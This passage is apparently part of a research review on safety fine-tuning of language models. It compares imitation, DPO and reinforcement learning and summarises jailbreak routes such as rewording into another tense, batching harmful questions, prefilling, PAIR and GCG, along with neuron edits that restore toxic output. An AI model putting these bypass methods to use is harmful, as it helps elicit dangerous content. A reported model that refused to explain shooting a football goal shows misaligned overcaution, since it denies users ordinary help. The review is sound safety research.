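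The researchers trained a linear probe to recognize toxic English comments. From mGPT's 196,608 neurons, they selected the 100 whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Of these, 36 were active on average while mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Several of them each promoted related words in many languages. One raised the probability of words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and French. Others are harder to interpret, and the researchers listed no toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36.

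They then changed the activations without any training. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising those of four neurons related to sex made the model continue harmless openings in Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text. After DPO on English pairs, the 36 neurons were less active in every language.

This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages and that DPO suppresses them. It is less clear how much of DPO's effect depends on them. A stronger test would be to restore their activations in the trained model and check whether the toxicity returns.

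If carry-over depends on shared neurons, it should be greatest for languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with sentence retrieval. For each of 200 prompts in another language, they checked whether the English sentence with the closest internal representation was the correct translation. The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage drop in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models. Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest drops.

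### The missing comparison with imitation

Li and colleagues tested only DPO, so their study can't show whether imitating the non-toxic continuations would have worked as well. They cite a 2023 study by Dementieva and colleagues as evidence that supervised detoxification carries over poorly between languages. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) cites the same study as evidence that such detoxification can carry over.

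Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared the two methods directly by training four chat models on the same English pairs, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred continuations. The table gives the average toxicity score of the most toxic of 25 continuations in the 16 languages other than English.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
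| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.472 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

Imitation made all four models more toxic, while DPO made them less toxic. Both methods used the same preferred text, so DPO's penalty on the toxic text probably explains most of the difference. However, the learning rate for imitation was 30 times as high as DPO's, which may also have increased toxicity somewhat.

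The imitation training also included no examples of how to respond to abuse. Its prompts were neutral encyclopedia passages, and the preferred continuations were ordinary text. A model trained to continue such passages faithfully may continue an abusive one abusively. The outputs fit this explanation. Before training, the least toxic continuations treated the abusive prompt as a quotation in a news story. The models trained with DPO kept doing this, while those trained to imitate the preferred text wrote the most explicit slurs. Training on polite replies or refusals to abusive prompts might have given a very different result.

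Imitation did carry over to other languages when the examples showed the desired behavior. In a separate experiment on stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 95,000 English sentences from a collection in which people had changed the gender, race or age of those mentioned. This reduced bias in other languages in nearly all cases and worked better than DPO on 1,100 pairs. The imitation data was far larger, so the result doesn't show that imitation is the better objective for this task.

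In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that imitating neutral text had unpredictable effects on toxicity. They fine-tuned Aya Expanse on 300 neutral sentences from one language at a time and measured toxicity in seven languages. Average toxicity was 23 percent before training. Training on Spanish sentences lowered it by 10.4 points, while training on English raised it by 2.0 points and training on Hindi raised it by 9.6. The Hindi sentences also raised toxicity in Hindi itself, by 12.7 points, so poor transfer between languages can't be the main problem.

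DPO also had drawbacks in the experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues. After DPO, Llama 3.1 switched to the wrong language more often. In one case, a German prompt that had drawn a toxic reply in German before DPO drew a harmless one in another language afterward. This switching doesn't explain the lower scores in the table, because they count only continuations in the language of the prompt. A measure of sentence similarity like the one in the earlier study predicted carry-over to other languages for Gemma but not for the other models. The amount of web text in a language predicted it more consistently, except for the Aya models. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend training in each language instead of relying on English.

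### Harmful requests in several languages

According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies found that preference training against malicious instructions carries over poorly to other languages, even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. Their own result may differ because they studied a different task. A model can avoid toxic text by suppressing neurons that promote toxic words in many languages, but it has to recognize what the user wants in order to refuse a request for dangerous instructions.

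Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* that DPO did not beat imitation on harmful requests, as it should have if the objective were the main reason for its success elsewhere. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it in those languages and six others. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the six unseen languages on MultiJail, a set of translated harmful requests.

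| Language | No added training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14.0 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Vietnamese | 10.5 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Korean | 13.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Thai | 9.5 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| Javanese | 19.7 | 35.9 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Swahili | 94.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 95.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best in four of the six languages. It did much worse than the other methods in Javanese, but not on a second set of requests, where its rate was 16.6 percent and DPO's was 17.0 percent. Across all ten languages, the two methods' rates on the second set were nearly equal, at 19.0 and 18.9 percent. None of the methods helped in Swahili.

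*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised fine-tuning and DPO on one set of preference data in six languages. Training and testing used the same six, so the results don't show how either method affects safety in unseen languages. Harmful responses from an 8-billion-parameter Aya model fell by 56.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and by 54.7 percent when DPO followed that fine-tuning. DPO alone was less effective, with human raters judging 38.3 percent of responses harmful, compared with 25.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 30.5 percent after both and 56.7 percent for the original model. The rejected responses came from capable chat models, and GPT-4 chose the preferred response in each pair, so many of the rejected ones may have been harmless. If so, DPO would have had little harmful text to penalize.

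DPO looked better than supervised fine-tuning alone when Aakanksha and colleagues held out one kind of harm. They separated general harms, which people recognize everywhere, from "local" harms, which depend on a particular culture, such as hostility toward a regional minority. When the safety data contained only local harms, supervised fine-tuning reduced general harms by 69.5 percent, and adding DPO increased this to 77.8 percent. When the data contained both kinds, the reductions were 65.1 percent without DPO and 64.3 percent with it. Adding examples of the tested harms should not make a method worse, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

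*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained only the safety pathways that several languages share inside a model, and reports lower attack success rates than with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or ORPO. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a method for Singlish that cut toxicity by 99 percent. The method combined supervised fine-tuning with KTO, a preference method that does not need paired responses, so the overall figure doesn't separate their effects. The review also describes an attempt to copy a stronger model's refusals, which raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because some of the refusals were ambiguous.

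These results don't support a general advantage for penalties across languages. Penalties have the clearest advantage on toxic continuations, where the imitation examples did not show the model how to respond to abuse. The two methods have performed more similarly on harmful requests, and adding DPO after supervised fine-tuning brought no clear overall gain in the study by Aakanksha and colleagues.

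### A change of grammar

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that models often failed to refuse harmful requests after a simple grammatical rewording. Most of the models had been trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and one had also been trained with DPO and against automated attacks, so the failures can't be attributed to imitation alone. The researchers fixed the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to imitate refusals of reworded requests.

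They contrast this failure with carry-over between languages, and suggest that models represent translations of a sentence similarly but must represent its tenses differently. They cite the DPO study by Li and colleagues as evidence that refusal training carries over between languages, but that study measured toxic continuations and did not test refusals, so the contrast is weaker than it appears.

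### Harmful questions among harmless ones

In batch prompting, developers put several questions in one prompt to reduce computing costs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that a model may answer a harmful question in a batch even if it refuses the same question alone. On 100 harmful questions, the average attack success rate across six models rose from about 1 percent to 62 percent. The batch instructions alone do not explain this increase, since they succeeded only 1 to 3 percent of the time with a single question.

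The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B on 500 batches of five questions, each with one harmful question at a random position. They used either supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses or DPO, which trains a model to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. The test batches had 12 questions and combined new harmful questions with harmless math problems. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over different positions of the harmful question.

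| Model and test set | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 41.3 | 23.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama, StrongREJECT | 49.2 | 29.8 | 0.6 |
| Phi-4, JailbreakBench | 28.3 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| Phi-4, StrongREJECT | 34.5 | 9.9 | 0.3 |

DPO achieved this in two passes through the data for Llama and one for Phi-4, while supervised fine-tuning took six for Llama and four for Phi-4. This is one of the largest advantages preference training has shown in any direct comparison. It also fits the pattern in earlier experiments, because both models already refused nearly all of the harmful questions when asked them on their own.

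Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a weak preference for safe responses when questions come in batches. They scored possible responses with four public reward models and found that the score advantage of refusing only the harmful question shrank as the batch grew. They think DPO restores that preference, while supervised fine-tuning only makes the model familiar with batches. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits the argument behind the ripple effect, since the harmful answer is much the same whether the question comes alone or in a batch.

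Measurements inside Llama suggest that it still detected the harmful question. A linear probe at the end of that question put the probability of harm at 91 percent. At the end of the whole prompt, the probability fell from 85 percent with two questions to 17 percent with ten. Training on harmful answers could help because it acts while the model is writing the answer, when the harm is again apparent. The researchers did not test this explanation.

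Because the training data already contained batches, the experiment tests whether the training carries over to larger batches and new content, not whether it carries over from single questions to batches. To test that, researchers would have to apply both objectives to single questions only and then test the models on batches.

Another test on Llama used math problems, coin-flip puzzles, general instructions or a mixture as the harmless questions. The attack success rate ranged from 42 to 57 percent for the original model and fell to zero for all four after DPO. Only the general instructions resembled the harmless questions in the training data. Kim and colleagues report no results from this test for supervised fine-tuning.

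The researchers also checked whether DPO had taught the models to refuse every batch. On batches of 12 math problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.7 percent and Phi-4's fell from 94.3 to 92.5 percent, so the models still answered harmless batches. But a model that refused an entire batch whenever it contained one harmful question would also pass this check and have an attack success rate of zero. To rule that out, they would need to report how often the trained models answered the harmless questions in mixed batches.

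## Penalties on responses the model produces itself

Most of the penalties described so far apply to harmful answers collected before training. Reinforcement learning instead penalizes answers the model writes during training when a grader scores them below average.

### How GRPO turns scores into penalties

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and gives each response a reward $r_i$. The response's advantage is

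$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The earlier model responds to a harmful request with a refusal (probability 0.40), harmful wording A (0.30), harmful wording B (0.20) or something else (0.10). If a group of four responses contains two refusals, one A and one B, and the grader gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to a harmful one, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Each refusal therefore has an advantage of 1, and each harmful answer has an advantage of −1.

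For a single choice, a training step moves the logits by the average of $A_i g_i$. The advantages sum to zero, so the effects on responses outside the group cancel, much as they do in DPO. With a step of size 1, the refusal's logit rises by 0.5 and the logits of A and B each fall by 0.25. The new probabilities are 0.574 for the refusal, 0.203 for A, 0.136 for B and 0.087 for the rest. Gradient ascent on A alone had raised B's probability to 0.222.

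GRPO lowers the probability of B here because the model happened to write it. To penalize B with a fixed dataset, the developer would have had to collect it in advance. GRPO also needs no example refusals, because the model writes the refusals in the group too.

Over many groups, a response's logit moves roughly in proportion to how often the model gives that response. The penalty therefore fades as a harmful answer becomes rare, as in unlikelihood training. Training thus penalizes improbable text only slightly, which helps because squeezing is worst there. However, it also seldom penalizes harmful answers that the model rarely gives but an attacker could still elicit.

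### When every sampled answer is harmful

If all four answers are harmful, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the chance that a group contains both safe and harmful responses as

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the probability of a safe response. With groups of eight, the chance is 99 percent when $p$ is 0.5 but only 8 percent when $p$ is 0.01. In their preliminary experiments, half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

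A graded reward doesn't fully solve this. If three answers score 0 and a slightly less harmful one scores 0.3, the last has an advantage of 1.73, and training makes it more likely even though it is still harmful.

One remedy is to bring back imitation, as Chen and colleagues did by adding a term for imitating safe example responses to their version of GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, removing that term from their complete method raised the average error across four tests, three of harmful requests and one of over-refusal, from 1.9 to 4.7 percent. In a simpler version, adding the term lowered the reported error from 5.2 to 2.4 percent. If that is the same average, the 2.4 percent must be a mistake, because over-refusal in that run was 14.4 percent, which alone would contribute 3.6 points.

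*CHASE* (2026) used the model's own refusals instead. GRPO raised the model's refusal rate on adversarially reworded requests from zero to 48 percent. The researchers then sampled many responses from the resulting model, picked out the refusals and trained the model to imitate them. For requests it never refused, they generated refusals with another model.

Responses sampled from the model also don't cover prefilling, because a model that refuses from the first word never writes the middle of a harmful answer. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore started some of the training responses in *From Shallow to Deep* with a compliant phrase or part of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The penalty grew with every further harmful token, so continuations that broke off early scored best. After this training, prefilling never succeeded against any of the four models they tested, including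 Llama 2 7B Chat, where it had succeeded 27 percent of the time. Harmful openings in the training data had a similar effect when models were trained to imitate refusals in the DOOR experiments.

### The TARS comparison

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with imitation and DPO from the same starting point. Its method, TARS, trains a model to reason in writing before it answers. As a warm-up, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger reasoning model. They then applied GRPO to 2,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt.

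For harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. The reward was 1 if the final answer's highest score, $s$, was below 0.1, and $1-s$ otherwise. For harmless prompts, a separate reward model scored helpfulness. A response without properly marked reasoning got a reward of zero.

Kim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model to imitate eight DeepSeek-R1 responses to each of the same prompts. For DPO, they ranked eight responses with the TARS reward, formed four pairs from them and added an imitation term. They also ran reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They matched the amount of computation across methods and repeated each method with harmful prompts making up 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the data.

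TARS had the best trade-off between safety and over-refusal when the models were tested on HarmBench requests under four kinds of attack and on harmless XSTest prompts. Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made TARS safer but also made it refuse more, while the share hardly affected safety after supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better overall than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, although it did worse against GCG.

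The models were trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts. When they completed their reasoning, PAIR, the repeated-rewriting attack, succeeded about 6 percent of the time against models trained with TARS and 27 percent against those trained with supervised fine-tuning. GCG succeeded 7 percent of the time against TARS and 17 percent against supervised fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to improve the supervised baseline. They generated 16 responses per prompt and kept the eight with the highest TARS reward, then trained at two learning rates. They also reused the harmful prompts from the warm-up and trained for twice as many passes. Neither change made the model much safer, and the learning rate mattered more than the choice of responses or the amount of training.

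This result is weaker evidence against imitating refusals than it seems. The main supervised run copied DeepSeek-R1's answers, which the researchers had not selected for safety. In one published sample, a model from this run was asked for an article calling the September 11 attacks a hoax, and it wrote a long, muddled article on the subject. Selecting the best eight of 16 responses should have helped, but only if DeepSeek-R1 gave enough safe ones. The supervised runs also used learning rates of at least 0.0001. The researchers had already found that a warm-up at that rate, with more passes through the data, gave worse results than one with a lower rate and fewer passes, but they report no baseline at the lower rate.

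The DPO result is more informative about penalties. DPO had a penalty term and ranked its responses with the same reward as TARS, but its trade-off was worse. Penalizing a fixed set of responses was evidently not enough here, although DPO's learning rate was also high and the lower-ranked response in a pair may often have been safe.

Kim and colleagues also retrained Circuit Breaker models without XSTest prompts in the training data. The Llama-3-8B version had a slightly worse trade-off than TARS, and the Mistral-7B version over-refused heavily because it wrote gibberish. The comparison can help someone choose a model, but it can't isolate the effect of the method because these models started from different and much larger base models.

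In an early run that rewarded only safety and used only harmful prompts, responses became short and the model learned to refuse almost by default. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned about the risk of injuring other players and declined to explain. Training that penalizes the model's own responses therefore needs to include harmless prompts, just as a penalty on fixed data needs a retain set.

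### Reinforcement learning and imitation on larger reasoning models

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two approaches on larger models. They used REINFORCE++, which also samples the model's own responses and makes those with negative advantages less likely. The prompts came from STAR-1, a small set of safety examples with written reasoning. In one supervised run, the model was trained to imitate the STAR-1 responses, and in another, those in SafeChain, a larger set. The table gives average safety scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

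| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Imitation, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Imitation, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest on both models, but its lead over imitation on the better dataset was far smaller than the gap between the two imitation datasets. AIR-Bench scores are refusal rates, and Jia and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so part of the lead could come from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. They also did not test targeted jailbreak attacks. Accuracy on math problems held up well after reinforcement learning, which rules out serious general damage.

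Chen and colleagues compared plain GRPO with ThinkSafe, a supervised method that trains a model on safe responses it generated itself, and found that the better method depended on the model. On disguised WildJailbreak requests, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses 30.1 percent of the time after GRPO and 7.4 percent after ThinkSafe. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses 12.4 percent of the time after GRPO and 21.2 percent after ThinkSafe, but GRPO also made it refuse 25.6 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6 percent for ThinkSafe.

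ThinkSafe uses no penalty, so its success on Qwen3 suggests that imitation can work very well when the examples resemble what the model would write itself. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage in other studies may also come from using the model's own text rather than from penalizing part of it.

### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave the reasoning and the answer opposite rewards. On harmful prompts, their method, SEAR, rewards reasoning that explores how to comply, up to a limit, and rewards a safe final answer. GRPO calculates one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens, so training can make a response's overly cautious reasoning less likely and its safe answer more likely.

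The aim was to reduce over-refusal by having the model consider what a request might mean before deciding. Kim and Kumar combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score from 0 to 1. SEAR scored 0.930, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer scored 0.892. Both methods started from the TARS warm-up model, and the researchers averaged the parameters of four training runs for each.

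Another test prefilled the models' reasoning with several harmful sentences. On one set of harmful requests, the average safety score of the final answer was 0.901 for SEAR, 0.869 for the answer-only reward and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size. SEAR had learned to write harmful reasoning and still give a safe answer, so the penalty on harmful answers can't have worked by removing its ability to produce harmful text.

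For the supervised baseline, an uncensored model wrote the harmful beginning of each line of reasoning, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned it toward a safe answer. The baseline used the same prompts and starting model as SEAR, but its combined score was lower, particularly because of jailbreaks. The paper describes it as both "compliant" and prone to over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile. Kim and Kumar chose a single supervised model by its validation loss and don't mention averaging several, which may have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Because other models wrote the baseline's examples, the two methods differ in the source of their training text as well as in the use of a penalty.

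### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

The safe-completion paper by Yuan and colleagues asks a different question: what the grader should reward. In OpenAI's earlier reinforcement learning, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. The new reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation of the content policy has $s = 0$, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. Minor violations get something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, or it can consist of a clear explanation and a safe alternative.

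Suppose a model gives four responses to a risky chemistry question. Full instructions have $s = 0$ and $h = 1$, a curt refusal has $s = 1$ and $h = 0.2$, a general overview has $s = 1$ and $h = 0.7$, and a slightly too detailed overview has $s = 0.5$ and $h = 0.9$. Their rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.45, with an average of 0.34. Training with GRPO-style advantages would make the curt refusal less likely, as well as the full instructions. It would also make the slightly too detailed overview more likely, though it would reinforce the general overview more strongly.

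Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in safety training, using a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, but one learned to refuse or comply, while the other learned to give the most helpful answer the policy allowed. The experiment therefore compares two training targets and doesn't test reinforcement learning against imitation.

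The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on plainly benign or malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets the lowest score, so some of this gain comes from how the researchers defined helpfulness.

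When the safe-completion model broke the policy, the harm was usually less severe. It did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious requests about illegal activity, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that gives partial credit for small violations.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They also gave the worst rating to a third fewer responses from the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal model's 30 percent of the time.

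OpenAI also used safe completions in GPT-5. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of those from o3, which was trained with refusals. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

### Which part of reinforcement learning does the work

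Replacing imitation with reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty, a grader and training on the model's own responses all at once. Some studies also add written reasoning. The table shows what differs in the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Penalty | Source of responses | Written reasoning | Grader or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARS and imitation of the best eight responses | Differs | Differs | Same | Same |
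| TARS and DPO | Both have one | Differs | Same | Same |
| TARS and reinforcement learning without reasoning | Both have one | Same | Differs | Same |
| Reinforcement learning and STAR-1 imitation | Differs | Differs | Same | Differs |
| SEAR and a reward for the answer only | Both have one | Same | Same | Differs |
| Safe completions and refusal training | Both have one | Same | Same | Differs |

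None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty, though the third isolates the effect of written reasoning, which clearly helped. The best evidence on whether the source of the responses matters is an ablation in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on responses from either the current model or a running average of its recent versions. Using the current model gave better safety scores, even though the two sources must have been fairly similar.

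Zhou and colleagues came close to ablating the penalty alone. When they removed the harm score from their reward, the model became much more vulnerable to GCG. But the harm score determines which responses training makes more likely as well as which it makes less likely, so removing it eliminated both the reward for safe responses and the penalty on harmful ones.

A cleaner test would train one model only on responses with negative advantages and another only on responses with positive advantages, using the same prompts, grader and sampling. None of the safety studies here reports such a test. It would be especially useful because endpoint probing found that the penalties in GRPO moved a model away from its final answers, so their benefit can't be assumed.

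Researchers have tested penalties on a model's own responses using reasoning problems, where the grader checks whether an answer is correct. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-4B trained only by penalizing its wrong answers was about as accurate on a single attempt as models trained with GRPO or PPO. Its answers also stayed more varied than those of a model trained only on correct answers. The researchers suggest that penalizing mistakes moves probability to other plausible answers, many of which are correct.

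*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on wrong answers alone worked about as well as training on correct ones when the model was already good at the task, but brought no noticeable improvement when the model was weak at it. This fits the preference-training experiments, where penalties seemed to work best on models that already refused many harmful requests.

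## Evidence from inside the model: suppressed concept or suppressed wording

Training a model against some harmful text can reduce other harmful text in two ways. It may suppress a concept, meaning an internal feature that many harmful outputs share, or it may suppress wording, such as swear words, stock openings or the usual layout of an answer.

If training suppresses a concept, the protection should extend to new phrasings and languages, and the model should still be able to use the same words in harmless text. If it suppresses wording, the protection should fail once the opening words or the style change, and the model should get worse at writing harmless text with the same wording.

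Behavior alone often can't show whether training suppressed a harmful concept or only its wording, because a new harmful answer usually shares both content and wording with the ones penalized in training. Studies of a model's internals can help, but some of their evidence, such as the clusters of harmful answers in the ripple-effect study, is only correlational. Causal evidence comes from changing an activation or a parameter and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

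### DPO and toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They first used about 560,000 online comments to train a linear probe on the model's internal state at the last layer. The probe could distinguish toxic comments from non-toxic ones with 94 percent accuracy.

Lee and colleagues collected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction, out of those that MLP neurons add to the hidden state. Many promoted groups of related words, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" for one vector and obscenities for others. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer while the model generated text cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the link to toxic text is causal.

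Lee and colleagues then applied DPO to pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. Training barely changed the parameters, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between old and new values throughout the model. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but the hidden states reaching the neurons that activate those vectors had shifted, so the neurons were less active. They call this shift an offset.

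The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If the activation is −0.1, the neuron adds −0.1 times its value vector to the hidden state. Moving that vector in one direction therefore pushes the hidden state slightly in the opposite direction, and thousands of these pushes add up to the offset.

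To test this account, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons easier to activate. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. This is good causal evidence that DPO had not erased the ability to write toxic text. DPO may still have suppressed the concept rather than particular wording, since the neurons it avoided each covered a range of related words.

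### A small shift in nearly every neuron

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, found this account incomplete. The researchers took four models before DPO and set the activations of each model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this patch should have reproduced most of its effect.

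| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of them pushed the hidden state less toward toxicity, and the others pushed it more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered activations in the neurons that pointed toward toxicity and raised them in those that pointed away. Each group held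 about a quarter of these neurons in Llama, but in GPT-2, 90 percent of them had negative activations.

Patching all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in the other two models. This result is partly built in, because the groups contain every neuron whose push toward toxicity fell. In a more demanding test that used no information from DPO, the researchers changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, choosing the neurons and the direction of each change by comparison with the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, although the text matched real Wikipedia sentences less closely.

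These results don't contradict the experiment with seven neurons. Amplifying a few neurons shows that they can still make the model produce toxic text, while patching shows that most of DPO's effect came from changes outside them.

These findings support suppression along a direction that much toxic text shares, and that direction looks like a concept. However, the researchers got results close to DPO's when they replaced the probe with the difference between the average vectors of five offensive words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "peace". The concept of toxicity is therefore hard to separate from its vocabulary. The neurons that promoted related toxic words in several languages suggest something broader than English wording, but dangerous instructions would be a better test because they consist mostly of ordinary words.

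Neither study trained a model only to imitate the non-toxic text, so their results don't show whether DPO's penalty on toxic text caused the shifts. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's link to the reference model kept the changes small. If so, gradient ascent, which has no such link, might change a model differently.

### Imitation, DPO and unlearning on artificial data

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared the methods directly in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using an artificial language and models of about three million parameters. Each request combined task tokens, which act as a verb such as "design", with text tokens, which act as an object such as "bicycle" or "bomb". Only the combination determined whether a request was unsafe. The correct response to a safe request was the text transformed by the tasks. For unsafe requests, the models learned to output a "null"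 token, which stands for a refusal.

The first method trained models to imitate only the correct responses, the second was DPO, and the third, unlearning, combined imitation with gradient ascent on the unwanted responses. All three taught the models to refuse more than 99 percent of plain unsafe requests. The table shows how accurately, in percent, the models trained at the higher of two learning rates still carried out disguised requests.

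| Training | One safe and one unsafe task | Safe and unsafe text mixed | Task token absent from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

The last column comes closest to testing wording alone. Each task token absent from safety training had a twin that was included and had exactly the same function, so the absent token was like a synonym or a translation. Suppressing the concept should have covered the absent token too, but all three methods failed almost completely.

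The test put penalties at a disadvantage, though. Safe and unsafe answers used the same symbols, so nothing in an answer alone marked it as harmful, and the main argument for penalties did not apply.

A second score for plain unsafe requests, which measures how accurately the models produced the forbidden answer, is more favorable to penalties. It was 51.6 percent after imitation, 11.8 after DPO and 5.0 after unlearning. The imitation model also output the null token 99.8 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues don't explain why its two figures add up to more than 100 percent, but the second score probably comes from giving the model the earlier tokens of the forbidden answer, as prefilling does. If so, the penalties were far better than imitation at stopping the model from continuing a forbidden answer, and the scores in the table may overstate how often the models would have complied without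 those tokens.

Safety training mostly changed the weights slightly, in a way that affected unsafe inputs and left safe ones alone. This change pushed unsafe inputs in directions that the original layer had hardly used, separating safe and unsafe inputs into clusters. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after imitation. Successful jailbreaks produced activations like those of safe inputs and barely triggered the change, though all of these findings are correlational.

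Jain and colleagues also scaled the change from training up or down. Scaling it up made the imitation model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe requests. Imitation had evidently produced a useful change that was too small. Some of the difference between imitation and penalties may therefore lie in how large a change they make rather than in what they suppress.

Similar clusters appear in Llama 2 and Llama 3 when the base models are compared with the chat versions. The chat versions differ from the base models in all their fine-tuning, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the three methods.

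### Why refusal training stays near the first words

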